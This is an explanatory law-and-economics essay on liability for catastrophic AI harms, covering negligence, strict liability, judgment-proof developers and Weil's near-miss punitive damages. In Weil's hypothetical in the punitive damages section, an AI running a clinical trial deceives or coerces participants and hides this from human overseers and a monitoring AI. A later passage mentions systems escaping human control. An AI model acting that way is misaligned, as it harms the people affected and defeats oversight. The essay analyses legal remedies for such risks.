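# Law-and-economics objections to after-the-fact liability for AI catastrophes

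## What after-the-fact liability is and how it is meant to deter

Ex post liability is a duty to pay for harm, which a court enforces after the harm has happened. Ex ante regulation consists of safety rules, tests or licences that apply before any harm happens. American law uses both for aviation, driving, nuclear power and food. Ex ante regulation is still limited for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California and New York make these companies adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, but Ketan Ramakrishnan, an associate professor at Yale Law School, calls the regulation of model development and release "anemic" in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The general law of accidents applies to most of what could go wrong.

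Some legal scholars think that tort law, suitably changed, should be the main defence against an AI catastrophe. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Gabriel Weil, 2024) is the fullest statement of this view. Weil argues that developers now impose risks on strangers without bearing the cost, which economists call an externality, and that the threat of having to pay would make them careful. Law and economics, the study of legal rules through the incentives they create, supplies the theory behind this argument and most of the objections to it.

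### What a plaintiff has to prove

A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. Weil gives car crashes, medical malpractice and trespass as examples in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. The injured person (the plaintiff) sues whoever is responsible and, if they win, collects compensatory damages, meaning money to cover the loss they suffered.

In an ordinary negligence claim, the plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Ramakrishnan discusses a suit against OpenAI in which the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life, alleges that the company's chatbot encouraged him. The duty is the one everybody owes, to take reasonable care not to injure people whom their conduct foreseeably endangers. For breach, the complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch ahead of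 Google. To prove causation, the estate must link that haste to Raine's death, which is the damage. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly. A judge decides what duty the law imposes, and a jury decides whether the company breached it.

The duty of care in negligence law covers injury to people and property, but it covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. This limit matters for larger disasters. If an AI system emptied bank accounts without injuring anyone or damaging property, the victims might have no claim.

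### Negligence, strict liability and products liability

Under negligence, a defendant pays only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Courts judge what was reasonable by looking at statutes, industry standards, expert opinion and earlier cases. Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only standard that clearly applies to AI developers today.

Strict liability does not require proof of breach. Someone who blasts rock or keeps a tiger pays for the resulting injuries however careful they were, because the law classes these activities as abnormally dangerous. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, reports that courts generally require an activity to be both dangerous and uncommon, and his title indicates that he thinks the second requirement is a mistake. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case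 law, lists six factors: how likely harm is, how grave it would be, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its value to the community outweighs its danger. Courts tend to start with the third factor, and if care can deal with the hazard, they see no reason to depart from negligence.

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) thought it conceivable that training a frontier model could qualify for strict liability, since only a handful of firms do it and the risks might prove unusually large. They also warned that courts rarely add to the list of qualifying activities, and usually decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable on this ground once a dangerous object has left its control. A released model has left its developer's control in at least some senses,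 and entirely if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.

Products liability covers defective goods. It mixes strict rules with rules that resemble negligence, in proportions that vary by state, though lawyers often describe it as strict. Its application to AI is unsettled. Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a summary of proposed legislation, says courts do not know whether to treat AI models as products. Even if courts did treat them as products, Ramakrishnan points out, the doctrine would not cover harms that occur without a commercial sale, such as those from a stolen model or one the developer runs only internally.

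### How the threat of payment changes conduct

The economic theory of deterrence assumes that a developer wants to minimize its total costs. The developer spends *x* on precautions, and an accident, which would cause harm *h*, has probability *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises. Society is best off when *x + p(x)h*, the cost of precautions plus the expected cost of accidents, is as small as possible. If the developer must pay *h* whenever an accident happens, its own expected costs equal that sum, so it will buy any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

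Suppose an AI model, if released as is, has a 2% chance of causing $500 million in damage to third parties. One round of safety testing would halve that chance, and a second, more expensive round would reduce it slightly further.

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 2% | $10 million | $10 million |
| One round of testing | $3 million | 1% | $5 million | $8 million |
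| Two rounds of testing | $7 million | 0.6% | $3 million | $10 million |

Under strict liability, the developer bears the full amount in the last column, so it chooses one round of testing. Negligence leads to the same choice for a different reason. If the court treats one round as reasonable care, a developer that tests once spends $3 million and owes no damages, while one that skips testing faces $10 million in expected damages. Two rounds would cost $7 million and provide no extra legal protection.

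Negligence can match strict liability's incentive for care only if the court knows which precautions were worth taking. Under strict liability, the court need only measure the harm, so Weil thinks it is the easier rule to apply. He adds that negligence requires only well-established safety practices, whereas a developer that pays for every accident has a reason to look for new precautions.

Care level is how carefully a developer does something. Activity level is how much of it the developer does, if any, and negligence and strict liability affect it differently. Suppose the release would earn the developer $6 million. Under negligence, the developer makes $3 million after one round of testing and goes ahead, but the release still carries $5 million of expected harm to strangers, so society loses $2 million. Under strict liability, the developer must also count that harm, which brings its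 costs to $8 million, so it holds the model back. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) set out the general result that a careful injurer who owes nothing for the remaining accidents will expand an activity past the socially desirable level, until it yields no further personal benefit.

Much of the case for strict liability for AI rests on this distinction. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares a developer to the driver of an SUV who runs someone over. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth making or required so large a vehicle. He argues that a court will likewise check that a developer did the usual testing, but will not ask whether it should have released a poorly understood model at all.

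Ramakrishnan disputes this. He argues that releasing a model despite a substantial remaining danger can itself be careless, and that courts have sometimes faulted the decision to engage in an activity at all. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites a 1951 case before the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in which Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without substantial risk, they should not play there. AI developers plead that they took reasonable precautions, and Ramakrishnan finds none that has defended itself by pleading that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour.

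Ramakrishnan seems right that nothing in the doctrine stops a court from condemning a release outright. His evidence is weaker on how courts would treat a small chance of enormous harm. The cricket club won its case because the chance of a ball hitting a passer-by was so slight, and Weil expects the defence "we took reasonable precautions" to succeed.

### The links in the chain

The catastrophes at issue would kill great numbers of people or do damage on the order of a trillion dollars. They are speculative in that they have no precedent and informed people disagree about how probable they are. The usual example is an engineered pandemic that an AI model helped to start. The disagreement about probability affects the calculation above. If a $1 trillion harm has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, its expected cost is $1 billion, and a $50 million precaution that removes the risk is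 well worth taking. If the chance is one in a million, the expected cost is $1 million, and the same precaution costs far more than it saves.

Even when everyone agrees on the odds, a future lawsuit affects a decision today only if several things happen in turn.

| What has to happen | Why critics think it may not |
| --- | --- |
| Someone traces the harm to a developer and its conduct | Victims may never learn that AI was involved, and models are opaque |
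| A victim sues | The loss may be spread thinly over many people and states; after the very worst events no court may be sitting |
| Judge and jury get the verdict and the sum right | They lack technical expertise, and they know how the story ended |
| The developer pays | The award may exceed everything it owns |
| The developer expected all this when it made its choice | Tort law develops slowly, and overconfident firms discount the danger |

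A weak link reduces the deterrent even if it never fails completely. If a developer expects victims to trace and sue over only one harm in four, the round of testing that saves the public $5 million saves the developer only $1.25 million, so the developer will not spend $3 million on it. Deterrence depends most directly on the last link, the developer's expectation of liability. Weil says this expectation shapes a company's decisions whether or not any award is ever made, so he would have legislatures announce the rules before the first case arises.

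The objection about innovation applies when every step in the deterrence argument holds. If the release in the example brought another $4 million of benefits to people who pay the developer nothing, society would gain $2 million from it. Under strict liability the developer still wouldn't release, because it would have to pay for the harm but couldn't charge for those benefits. Economists call this over-deterrence. Other critics accept much of the theory but prefer safety rules set in advance, which Shavell compared with liability in a well-known 1984 model.

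Few of the people who press these objections want developers to escape all liability. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues saw tort law as a complement to regulation and a stopgap until it arrives. When they wrote, van der Merwe was a research affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford non-profit, and Markus Anderljung was its head of policy. Their co-author Ramakrishnan now defends negligence against the stricter alternatives while calling advance regulation urgent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff question whether insurers would make AI companies safer, and Cristian Trout has written on insurance for catastrophic AI losses. Dean Ball, who lays out the basic doctrines in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, is warier of expanding liability. Kevin Frazier, an AI Innovation and Law Fellow at the University of Texas School of Law,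 is too. According to *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), Frazier supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules because he feared that fragmented state liability would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers.

### The proposals under attack

Weil is an associate professor of law at Touro University and a non-resident senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's notice of his talk *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. He proposes three main changes. Courts or legislatures would treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, so that strict liability applies. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities. And when a model causes harm that the developer can pay for but that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would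 add punitive damages on top of compensation, to charge the developer for the larger risk. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) also suggests paying part of those damages into an AI safety fund.

Renee Henson, then a visiting assistant professor at the University of Missouri School of Law, makes a different argument for strict liability. In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024), she applies the six factors for abnormally dangerous activities to a tool that hospitals use to pick patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had found in 2019 that the tool passed over Black patients who were sicker than the White patients it chose, because it used predicted health care spending as a measure of need. Henson concludes that using the tool is arguably abnormally dangerous. She would also drop two of the factors for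 AI, common usage and location, because AI is everywhere and most people do not know when they are encountering it.

The test case doesn't fit her argument well. Researchers found the flaw and identified its cause, which suggests that a careful designer might have avoided it. The factor courts weigh first is whether the risk would remain even if the designer took care. The case also isn't the kind of catastrophe Weil has in mind.

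Henson's remedy follows the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs nuclear accidents. Each reactor carries $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, all operators contribute to a shared pool, up to a cap. The total available exceeds $13 billion. Henson would license AI companies on similar terms, with basic insurance, a common pool and no liability beyond what those cover. Victims would get their money quickly and start-ups could afford the premiums. Weil objects that such a cap makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, and that it undermines deterrence by excusing developers from the very losses that make AI frightening.

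The newest proposal is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Alex Tsalidis is the named author of the bill, which is dated 24 July 2026 and which any state legislature could adopt. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so judges do not have to weigh the six factors. It applies once a model has caused 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 people, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Only companies that have used more than about 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run are liable. The bill exempts unaffiliated deployers, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users.

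Under the bill, if several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim can collect full damages from any one of them, leaving the developers to divide the cost among themselves. A developer that publishes a model's weights is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years, though the clause refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines. A developer cannot use its model's autonomy as a defense or shift the cost to its customers by contract. Victims can sue within six years of discovering the injury, and a state attorney general can also seek penalties.

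In its two-page summary of the bill, the institute justifies going so far by arguing that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. The bill relieves victims of proving fault, but they must still show that a frontier model caused the harm. It does not require insurance or provide punitive damages for near misses, so it does not cover a malfunction that kills ten people and could have killed a million. The largest developers could pay for $1 billion of damage. The institute's summary also warns of failures too large for any victim, deployer or insurer to absorb, but the bill makes no provision for a developer that cannot absorb them either.

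## Harms too large for any developer to pay

An engineered pandemic could cause damage worth far more than the total assets of the developer whose model helped start it. A court might order the developer to pay for all of the damage, but it would be unable to pay most of what it owed. Economists call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full amount it owes. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyzes how such a defendant behaves. In its simplest example, someone with $30,000 might cause an accident that would make him liable for $100,000. He can lose only $30,000, so he takes the same care as if the accident would cause $30,000 in damage.

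### What a developer with limited assets will pay for

Suppose a developer with assets *A* could cause a larger harm, *h*. The socially optimal spending on precautions, *x*, minimizes *x + p(x)h*, where *p(x)* is the probability of the harm. Under strict liability, the developer minimizes *x + p(x)A* instead, because it can lose no more than its assets. A developer that could pay only a tenth of the harm will turn down any precaution that doesn't reduce expected harm by at least ten times its cost. It will also take on too many risky projects. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses because it has only $100 million to lose.

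Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI developer that has $5 billion in assets, might cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and can choose among three safety regimes. In the table, the developer's total is the cost of the regime plus the probability of a catastrophe times $5 billion. Society's total uses the full $200 billion instead.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's total | Society's total |
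| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer buys only the basic regime. The advanced regime would cost it $40 million more but reduce its own expected loss by only $25 million, even though it would spare the public $1 billion in expected harm. Moving from the advanced to the comprehensive regime would cost another $150 million and be worth $20 million to the developer and $800 million to the public.

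A richer developer would choose the advanced regime if it had more than $8 billion, and the comprehensive regime if it had more than $37.5 billion, because cutting the chance of losing $37.5 billion by 0.4 percentage points is worth $150 million. A company of that size would take every available precaution, even though it could pay less than a fifth of the damage and would leave its victims more than $160 billion short.

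So a developer's inability to compensate its victims does not prove that liability fails to deter it. Even if a government fund paid every victim in full, the $5 billion developer would still stop at the basic regime, so full compensation does not prove that deterrence works either. Shavell treats the two failures as separate problems and suggests that victims' own insurance or a public fund could deal with compensation. To show that deterrence fails, a critic also has to say what the precautions cost and how much they reduce the risk.

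### How much today's developers could lose

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which developers could survive a sudden $20 billion liability. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so he thought the liability was extremely unlikely to ruin any of them. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere would plausibly fail. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic survived would depend on whether investors put in more money after a disaster.

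These figures date from mid-2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have grown since. Trout put OpenAI's 2024 revenue at $3.7 billion and Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $2 billion. By July 2026, their combined annualized revenue had reached $100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

Trout concludes that other distortions, above all the race for market share, matter at least as much as developers being judgment-proof. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. That may be right, but he chose $20 billion because insurers could feasibly cover most of it, and a trillion-dollar catastrophe would be fifty times larger.

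At that scale, it matters how one measures *A*. Trout, citing Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric's *Abatement, Care, and Compliance by Firms in Financial Distress* (2017), notes that owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its present assets. Market value includes those expected profits, so it is probably the better measure. The four giants were each worth trillions in mid-2025. A company worth $2 trillion has reason to take all of a $1 trillion harm into account, but only a fifth of a $10 trillion harm. For a company worth $300 billion, as OpenAI was in March 2025, those shares fall to 30% and 3%.

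If an AI system killed a million people and courts awarded $10 million for each death, the damages would total $10 trillion. Weil observes that such an event would bankrupt the developer, which would then have no financial reason to care whether the death toll rose further. The developer would still gain financially from making the catastrophe less likely, but not from a precaution that limited the deaths to one million instead of five million.

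There is good evidence that limited assets make companies less careful, though none of it concerns AI. Trout cites studies of environmental damage, including Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins's 1990 work on long-term hazards and Judson Boomhower's 2019 article on drilling, and calls the evidence strong. It is harder to know whether a company worth hundreds of billions reasons the same way about a remote chance of ruin.

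### When a court limits the award, or no court is left

A developer that still has money can also escape paying for a huge harm. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, judges sometimes limit a company's liability because they think "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability would be unfair or bad for society. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), which Ramakrishnan cites, New York's highest court refused to make accountants liable for negligence to a lender that had relied on their audit, because it feared such claims would have no limit.

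He also cites a more recent case that is closer to an AI catastrophe. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a man allegedly caught Covid-19 at work and infected his wife, who became seriously ill. The Supreme Court of California held that his employer owed her no duty of care, partly because of how such liability would affect the community. A judge could reason similarly about millions of claims over a pandemic that an AI model helped to start. The precedent is discouraging for victims, although few companies train frontier models, whereas every employer had to cope with Covid.

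A ruling of this kind would weaken deterrence more than bankruptcy does, because a developer that owes no duty loses nothing, while a bankrupt one loses everything it has. *A* in the calculation above would therefore fall to zero. Ramakrishnan counts the power to make such rulings as a strength of negligence law, because judges can use it to protect activities that benefit the public. But judges could also use it to excuse developers from liability for the largest harms. A legislature could remove much of this power by making liability strict, as the Future of Life Institute's bill would for frontier models, but no statute can increase what a bankrupt developer is able to pay.

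The third possibility is that nobody is left to sue, or no court is left. In the AXRP interview, Weil groups such events with ruinous but survivable ones as "practically non-compensable" harms, because either no one can sue or no one can collect the judgment. He also calls these risks uninsurable. The prospect of damages cannot deter a developer from risking human extinction, although its staff have the same reason as everyone else to avoid it.

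Trout's partial answer is that a developer that guards against lesser catastrophes will also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two have related causes. This seems likely for some precautions, such as blocking requests for help with dangerous pathogens. It seems much less likely for failures that appear only once a system is powerful enough to escape human control.

### Negligence and strict liability near insolvency

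Ramakrishnan argues that when a harm could bankrupt the developer, negligence will often deter better than strict liability. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, while the other earns more money but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, a jury might decide that a developer that chose the safer release took reasonable care, and the developer would keep its assets. If those assets are worth $800 billion, a 1% chance of losing them is an expected loss of $8 billion, so the developer would give up as much as $8 billion in profit to be sure of a verdict in its favour.

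Shavell's 1986 model contains the same idea. Under strict liability, care only reduces the chance of having to pay, while under negligence, enough care removes the liability altogether. The last bit of care needed to meet the negligence standard therefore brings a much larger benefit. In the model, injurers under negligence start taking proper care once their assets reach a certain level that is still below the size of the harm. With the same assets, they would take less care under strict liability.

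Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a general counsel can tell the firm's leaders that following best practice offers some protection against ruin, but that no such argument is available under strict liability. This slightly overstates the difference. Under strict liability, the lawyer could still argue that better safeguards make a disaster less likely, though not that they would protect the firm after one had happened.

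The trillion-dollar example supports his conclusion, but the example of the $5 billion developer supports it less well than he thinks. He writes that a negligence rule would give this developer a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive regimes. But the comprehensive regime costs $200 million, and the developer's expected loss with no precautions is only $100 million, so no liability rule could make it worth buying.

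Suppose the court requires the comprehensive regime, which has the lowest total cost to society. Complying would cost the developer $200 million, so it does better to buy the basic regime, for a total of $60 million, and go bankrupt if the catastrophe happens. This agrees with Shavell's result that injurers with few enough assets ignore the negligence standard and behave as they would under strict liability. If the court requires only the advanced regime, the developer complies, because $50 million with no damages to pay is less than $60 million, and the public is better protected than under the stricter requirement.

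Negligence still induces care at lower asset levels than strict liability does. Under negligence, the developer would meet a comprehensive standard once its assets passed $30 billion, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability. It would meet an advanced standard at $4 billion instead of $8 billion.

All of this assumes that courts can tell a careful developer from a careless one. In the advanced-standard example, if a jury is certain to find a developer with only the basic regime negligent, the advanced regime is worth its extra cost only if the developer expects it to bring a more than 60% chance of being cleared. If a jury is certain to clear a developer with the advanced regime, that regime is worth its extra cost only if the developer expects a more than 80% chance of being found negligent with the basic one. If the Future of Life Institute is right that victims cannot get at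 the evidence of negligence, careless developers would often escape liability, and the 80% threshold would not be met.

Ramakrishnan concedes much of this. He calls the insolvency problem "severe" even under negligence, because litigation is costly, the law is uncertain and courts make mistakes. He also wants judges to let juries infer negligence when a model has clearly malfunctioned, or even to make the developer prove that it was careful. He acknowledges that the developer would then have only a small chance of escaping liability. That would help victims, but in the $5 billion example it would remove the developer's reason to choose the advanced regime.

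Shavell assumed that care takes effort, not money. When care costs money, as safety testing does, the ranking reverses and strict liability produces more care than negligence, according to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*. This seems to be because a company headed for bankruptcy would lose the money to its victims anyway, so spending it on safety costs the owners less than it appears to. T. Randolph Beard described this effective subsidy in 1990. The subsidy hardly matters for rare catastrophes. If the $5 billion developer spends $50 million on the advanced regime and has a 0.5% chance of disaster, the subsidy is worth $250,000, far too little to change its choice.

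### Gambling to survive

Liability can also make a developer more reckless after a disaster. Suppose a developer with $5 billion has caused $20 billion of harm and expects to lose in court. It could rush out a new model that has a one-in-ten chance of earning $30 billion. If the model fails or causes a second disaster, the company goes bankrupt, as it would have anyway. Ramakrishnan calls this gambling for resurrection. The company may have time to try it, since van der Merwe and colleagues note that several years or even decades can pass between the filing of a claim and a final judgment.

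Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule might reduce the temptation, because the developer has a better chance of winning its case and may fear that reckless behaviour in the meantime will turn the jury against it. But he expects any exposure to ruinous liability to create this temptation to some degree. He worries most that a developer in financial trouble might race even faster towards superhuman AI.

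Poor profits can threaten a company's survival even without a lawsuit. Evans and Gilpatric compared this threat with that of accident costs. A firm threatened mainly by accident costs may take more care than is efficient, because its owners want to keep their future profits, while a firm threatened mainly by poor profits takes less care than Shavell's model predicts. Trout places many AI start-ups in the second group because they spend cash quickly and could lose their investors if they fall behind. He cites Nancy Rose's 1990 study of airlines and Randall Filer and Devra Golbe's 2003 work on workplace investment as evidence that firms in financial distress have worse safety records, but cautions that tight budgets alone could explain the pattern.

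One response is to hold others liable along with the developer. Shavell discusses holding a parent company liable for its subsidiary, which helps if the parent has assets and can control the subsidiary. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making officers and directors personally liable for certain catastrophes if they had not hired independent experts to investigate the risks. A director could not pay for the harm from a pandemic, but personal liability would give them a strong reason to hire the experts. Shavell also mentions criminal penalties, since the threat of prison may deter people who have no more money to lose.

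He is less enthusiastic about requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets. A chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage even though its expected damage is only $100,000. Requiring its owner to hold $2 million would shut out some firms willing to pay for the expected damage. A minimum set high enough to cover trillion-dollar harms would shut out almost every firm.

### Weil's case for strict liability

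Weil returned to the choice between the two standards in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (2026). In the passages that Ramakrishnan quotes, he argues that some failures will arise from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". In those cases, a court could not name a reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken, so negligence would have "no purchase". This extends his point about activity levels but does not directly answer the argument about insolvency.

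The extra expected harm a developer would pay for under strict liability depends on its assets. After the comprehensive regime, a 0.1% chance of a $200 billion catastrophe remains, which is $200 million in expected harm. A careful developer pays for none of it under negligence. Under strict liability, a developer with $5 billion in assets would pay for $5 million of it, which would rarely be enough to stop a release, and one with $100 billion would pay for $100 million. Weil's argument is therefore much stronger for the richest companies than for small ones, and it weakens for all of them as the possible harm grows.

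For harms too large for a developer to pay, Weil relies on the other two parts of his proposal, compulsory insurance and punitive damages. Current law greatly limits punitive damages, as the 2024 post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges.

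## Punitive damages for near misses

No court could collect a trillion dollars from a developer after a catastrophe, so Weil would use punitive damages to make the developer pay earlier, when its model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. Weil was due to present the idea again at Harvard in February 2026 (Harvard College, 2026). Ramakrishnan lists Weil's paper, retitled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, as forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027.

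Weil's usual example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It has trouble recruiting participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them. It hides this from its human overseers and from a less capable AI system that monitors it. The participants fall seriously ill and sue. Weil argues that whoever deployed the system could not have been confident beforehand that it would fail in such a limited way.

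In Weil's numerical example of this case, 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

A 0.2% chance of bankruptcy would cost a developer with $5 billion in assets an expected $10 million. The punitive award raises that cost to $2 billion, provided that a near miss is certain to come first.

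### The older multiplier rule

Economists had already proposed using punitive damages to make up for harm that compensation misses. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out the standard rule in *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998). A court should divide the harm, *H*, by the probability, *q*, that the injurer will be held liable for it. Total damages are *H/q*, of which *H* is compensation and the rest is punitive. If a chemical leak does $1 million of harm and victims trace only one leak in four, each judgment should be $4 million, so that the company pays $1 million per leak on average. If victims always trace the leak, the company owes no punitive damages, however badly it behaved.

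The multiplier rule increases damages to account for real injuries whose victims never sued or never won. Weil uses the same logic to justify extra damages for an injury that has not happened to anyone. He concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on unrealized risks.

Courts have not adopted even the multiplier rule. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, said this made him nervous about Weil's more ambitious version, Weil agreed that he should be nervous. Weil guesses that the argument persuades people who see tort law as a system of incentives, while many others think punitive damages exist to express society's disapproval.

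### The formula

Weil gives his formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A plaintiff's punitive award, *S*, is

*S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)*

*N* is the expected harm, at the time of training or deployment, from disasters too large for the developer to pay for. *C_P* is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and *C_T* is the total payable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause. In the clinical trial, *N* is $2 billion and each participant has suffered a hundredth of the payable harm. If the last fraction equals one, each participant receives $20 million.

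In that last fraction, *E_P* is an elasticity. It measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when the developer takes precautions that reduce the plaintiff's kind of injury. *E_P* is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. *E_A* is the average elasticity across all the payable harms.

Suppose the trial system also made billing errors that cost other patients $10 million. Preventing the deception has an elasticity of 1 and preventing the billing errors has an elasticity of 0.2, so the average is 0.6. The trial participants would share about $1.67 billion and the billing victims about $333 million. The total is still $2 billion, because the elasticities only determine how the plaintiffs divide it.

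This creates a problem when the only payable harm a system is likely to cause has little connection with the catastrophe. If billing errors were the only such harm, *E_P* would equal *E_A* and the billing victims would collect the whole $2 billion, although preventing billing errors would hardly make anyone safer. Weil does not seem to want this. He wrote in reply to comments on his earlier post that punitive damages should be available only to the extent that the best precautions against the small harm also reduce the large risk. Multiplying by *E_P* alone would achieve that. The billing victims would collect $400 million, but the developer would pay for only a fifth of the risk it had created.

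*N* also depends on where one sets the threshold above which a harm counts as too large to pay for. Weil used $1 trillion in his paper, but he told AXRP that the largest insurance policies seem to cover around $10 billion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for any developer that proved it could buy more coverage.

The other choice is how to value a death. In almost every American state, a wrongful death suit recovers what the survivors lost and nothing for the value of the life to the person who died. Taken literally, this rule would set damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero. Weil does not expect courts to go that far, but he wants legislatures to change the rule. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would add $80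 billion to *N*.

### When a near miss is unlikely

A $2 billion award makes the developer pay for the whole risk only if a near miss is certain. Suppose only one in ten risky deployments causes a harm that reveals the danger and that the developer can afford to pay for. The developer then expects to pay $200 million for a risk that costs the public $2 billion. The multiplier rule would therefore raise the award to $20 billion.

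Weil's formula produces this larger award only if *C_T* means expected harm, which is how he first describes it. Before deployment, a 10% chance of $10 million in injuries is an expected harm of $1 million. Each participant's $100,000 is a tenth of that $1 million, so each receives $200 million and the hundred together receive $20 billion. But later in the same post, he says that estimating *C_T* just means working out how much payable harm the system has actually done. The actual harm is $10 million, so the total stays at $2 billion and the developer isn't charged for nine-tenths of the risk. Only the first reading serves his stated goal, that developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

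The table leaves out the $10 million in compensation. It shows what full deterrence requires, what a company with $20 billion in assets would expect to pay under such an award, and what any solvent company would expect to pay if the award stayed at $2 billion.

| Chance that a near miss occurs | Award needed | Expected payment, company with $20 billion | Expected payment if the award stays at $2 billion |
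| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion | $2 billion | $200 million |
| 5% | $40 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 1% | $200 billion | $200 million | $20 million |

The judgment-proof problem therefore returns, because a developer can never expect to pay more than its assets multiplied by the chance of a near miss. For the developer with $5 billion, that limit is $500 million if the chance of a near miss is one in ten, which is a quarter of the risk it imposes. Weil accepts a version of this point. He told AXRP that if a system had carried something like a 50% chance of catastrophe, the award for a near miss would be too large to collect.

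Even so, $500 million is fifty times the $10 million that this developer would expect to lose from the catastrophe itself. Because near misses may be much more common than catastrophes, near-miss awards can greatly increase deterrence without making it complete. The gain disappears if near misses are as rare as catastrophes.

### The constitutional limit on ratios

Each trial participant would receive punitive damages of 200 times their compensation. If the court adjusted for a one-in-ten chance of a near miss, the ratio would be 2,000 to 1. The Supreme Court has held that the Due Process Clause forbids grossly excessive punitive awards, and it has struck down awards with lower ratios than Weil's.

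*BMW v. Gore* (1996) concerned a damaged car that BMW had repainted and sold as new, which cost the buyer about $4,000. The Alabama courts awarded him $2 million in punitive damages, 500 times his loss. The Supreme Court overturned the award and told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm or potential harm to the plaintiff, and how it compares with civil penalties for similar conduct.

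*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) tightened the second test. State Farm had refused in bad faith to settle claims against a customer, and a Utah court awarded $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court struck down the punitive award and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process. At nine to one, the clinical trial participants would share $90 million in punitive damages, or 4.5% of the $2 billion needed under Weil's calculation.

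The Utah court had justified its award partly by finding that State Farm's misconduct would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. This was an argument for a multiplier, and the Supreme Court replied that this reasoning had little to do with the harm to the Campbells.

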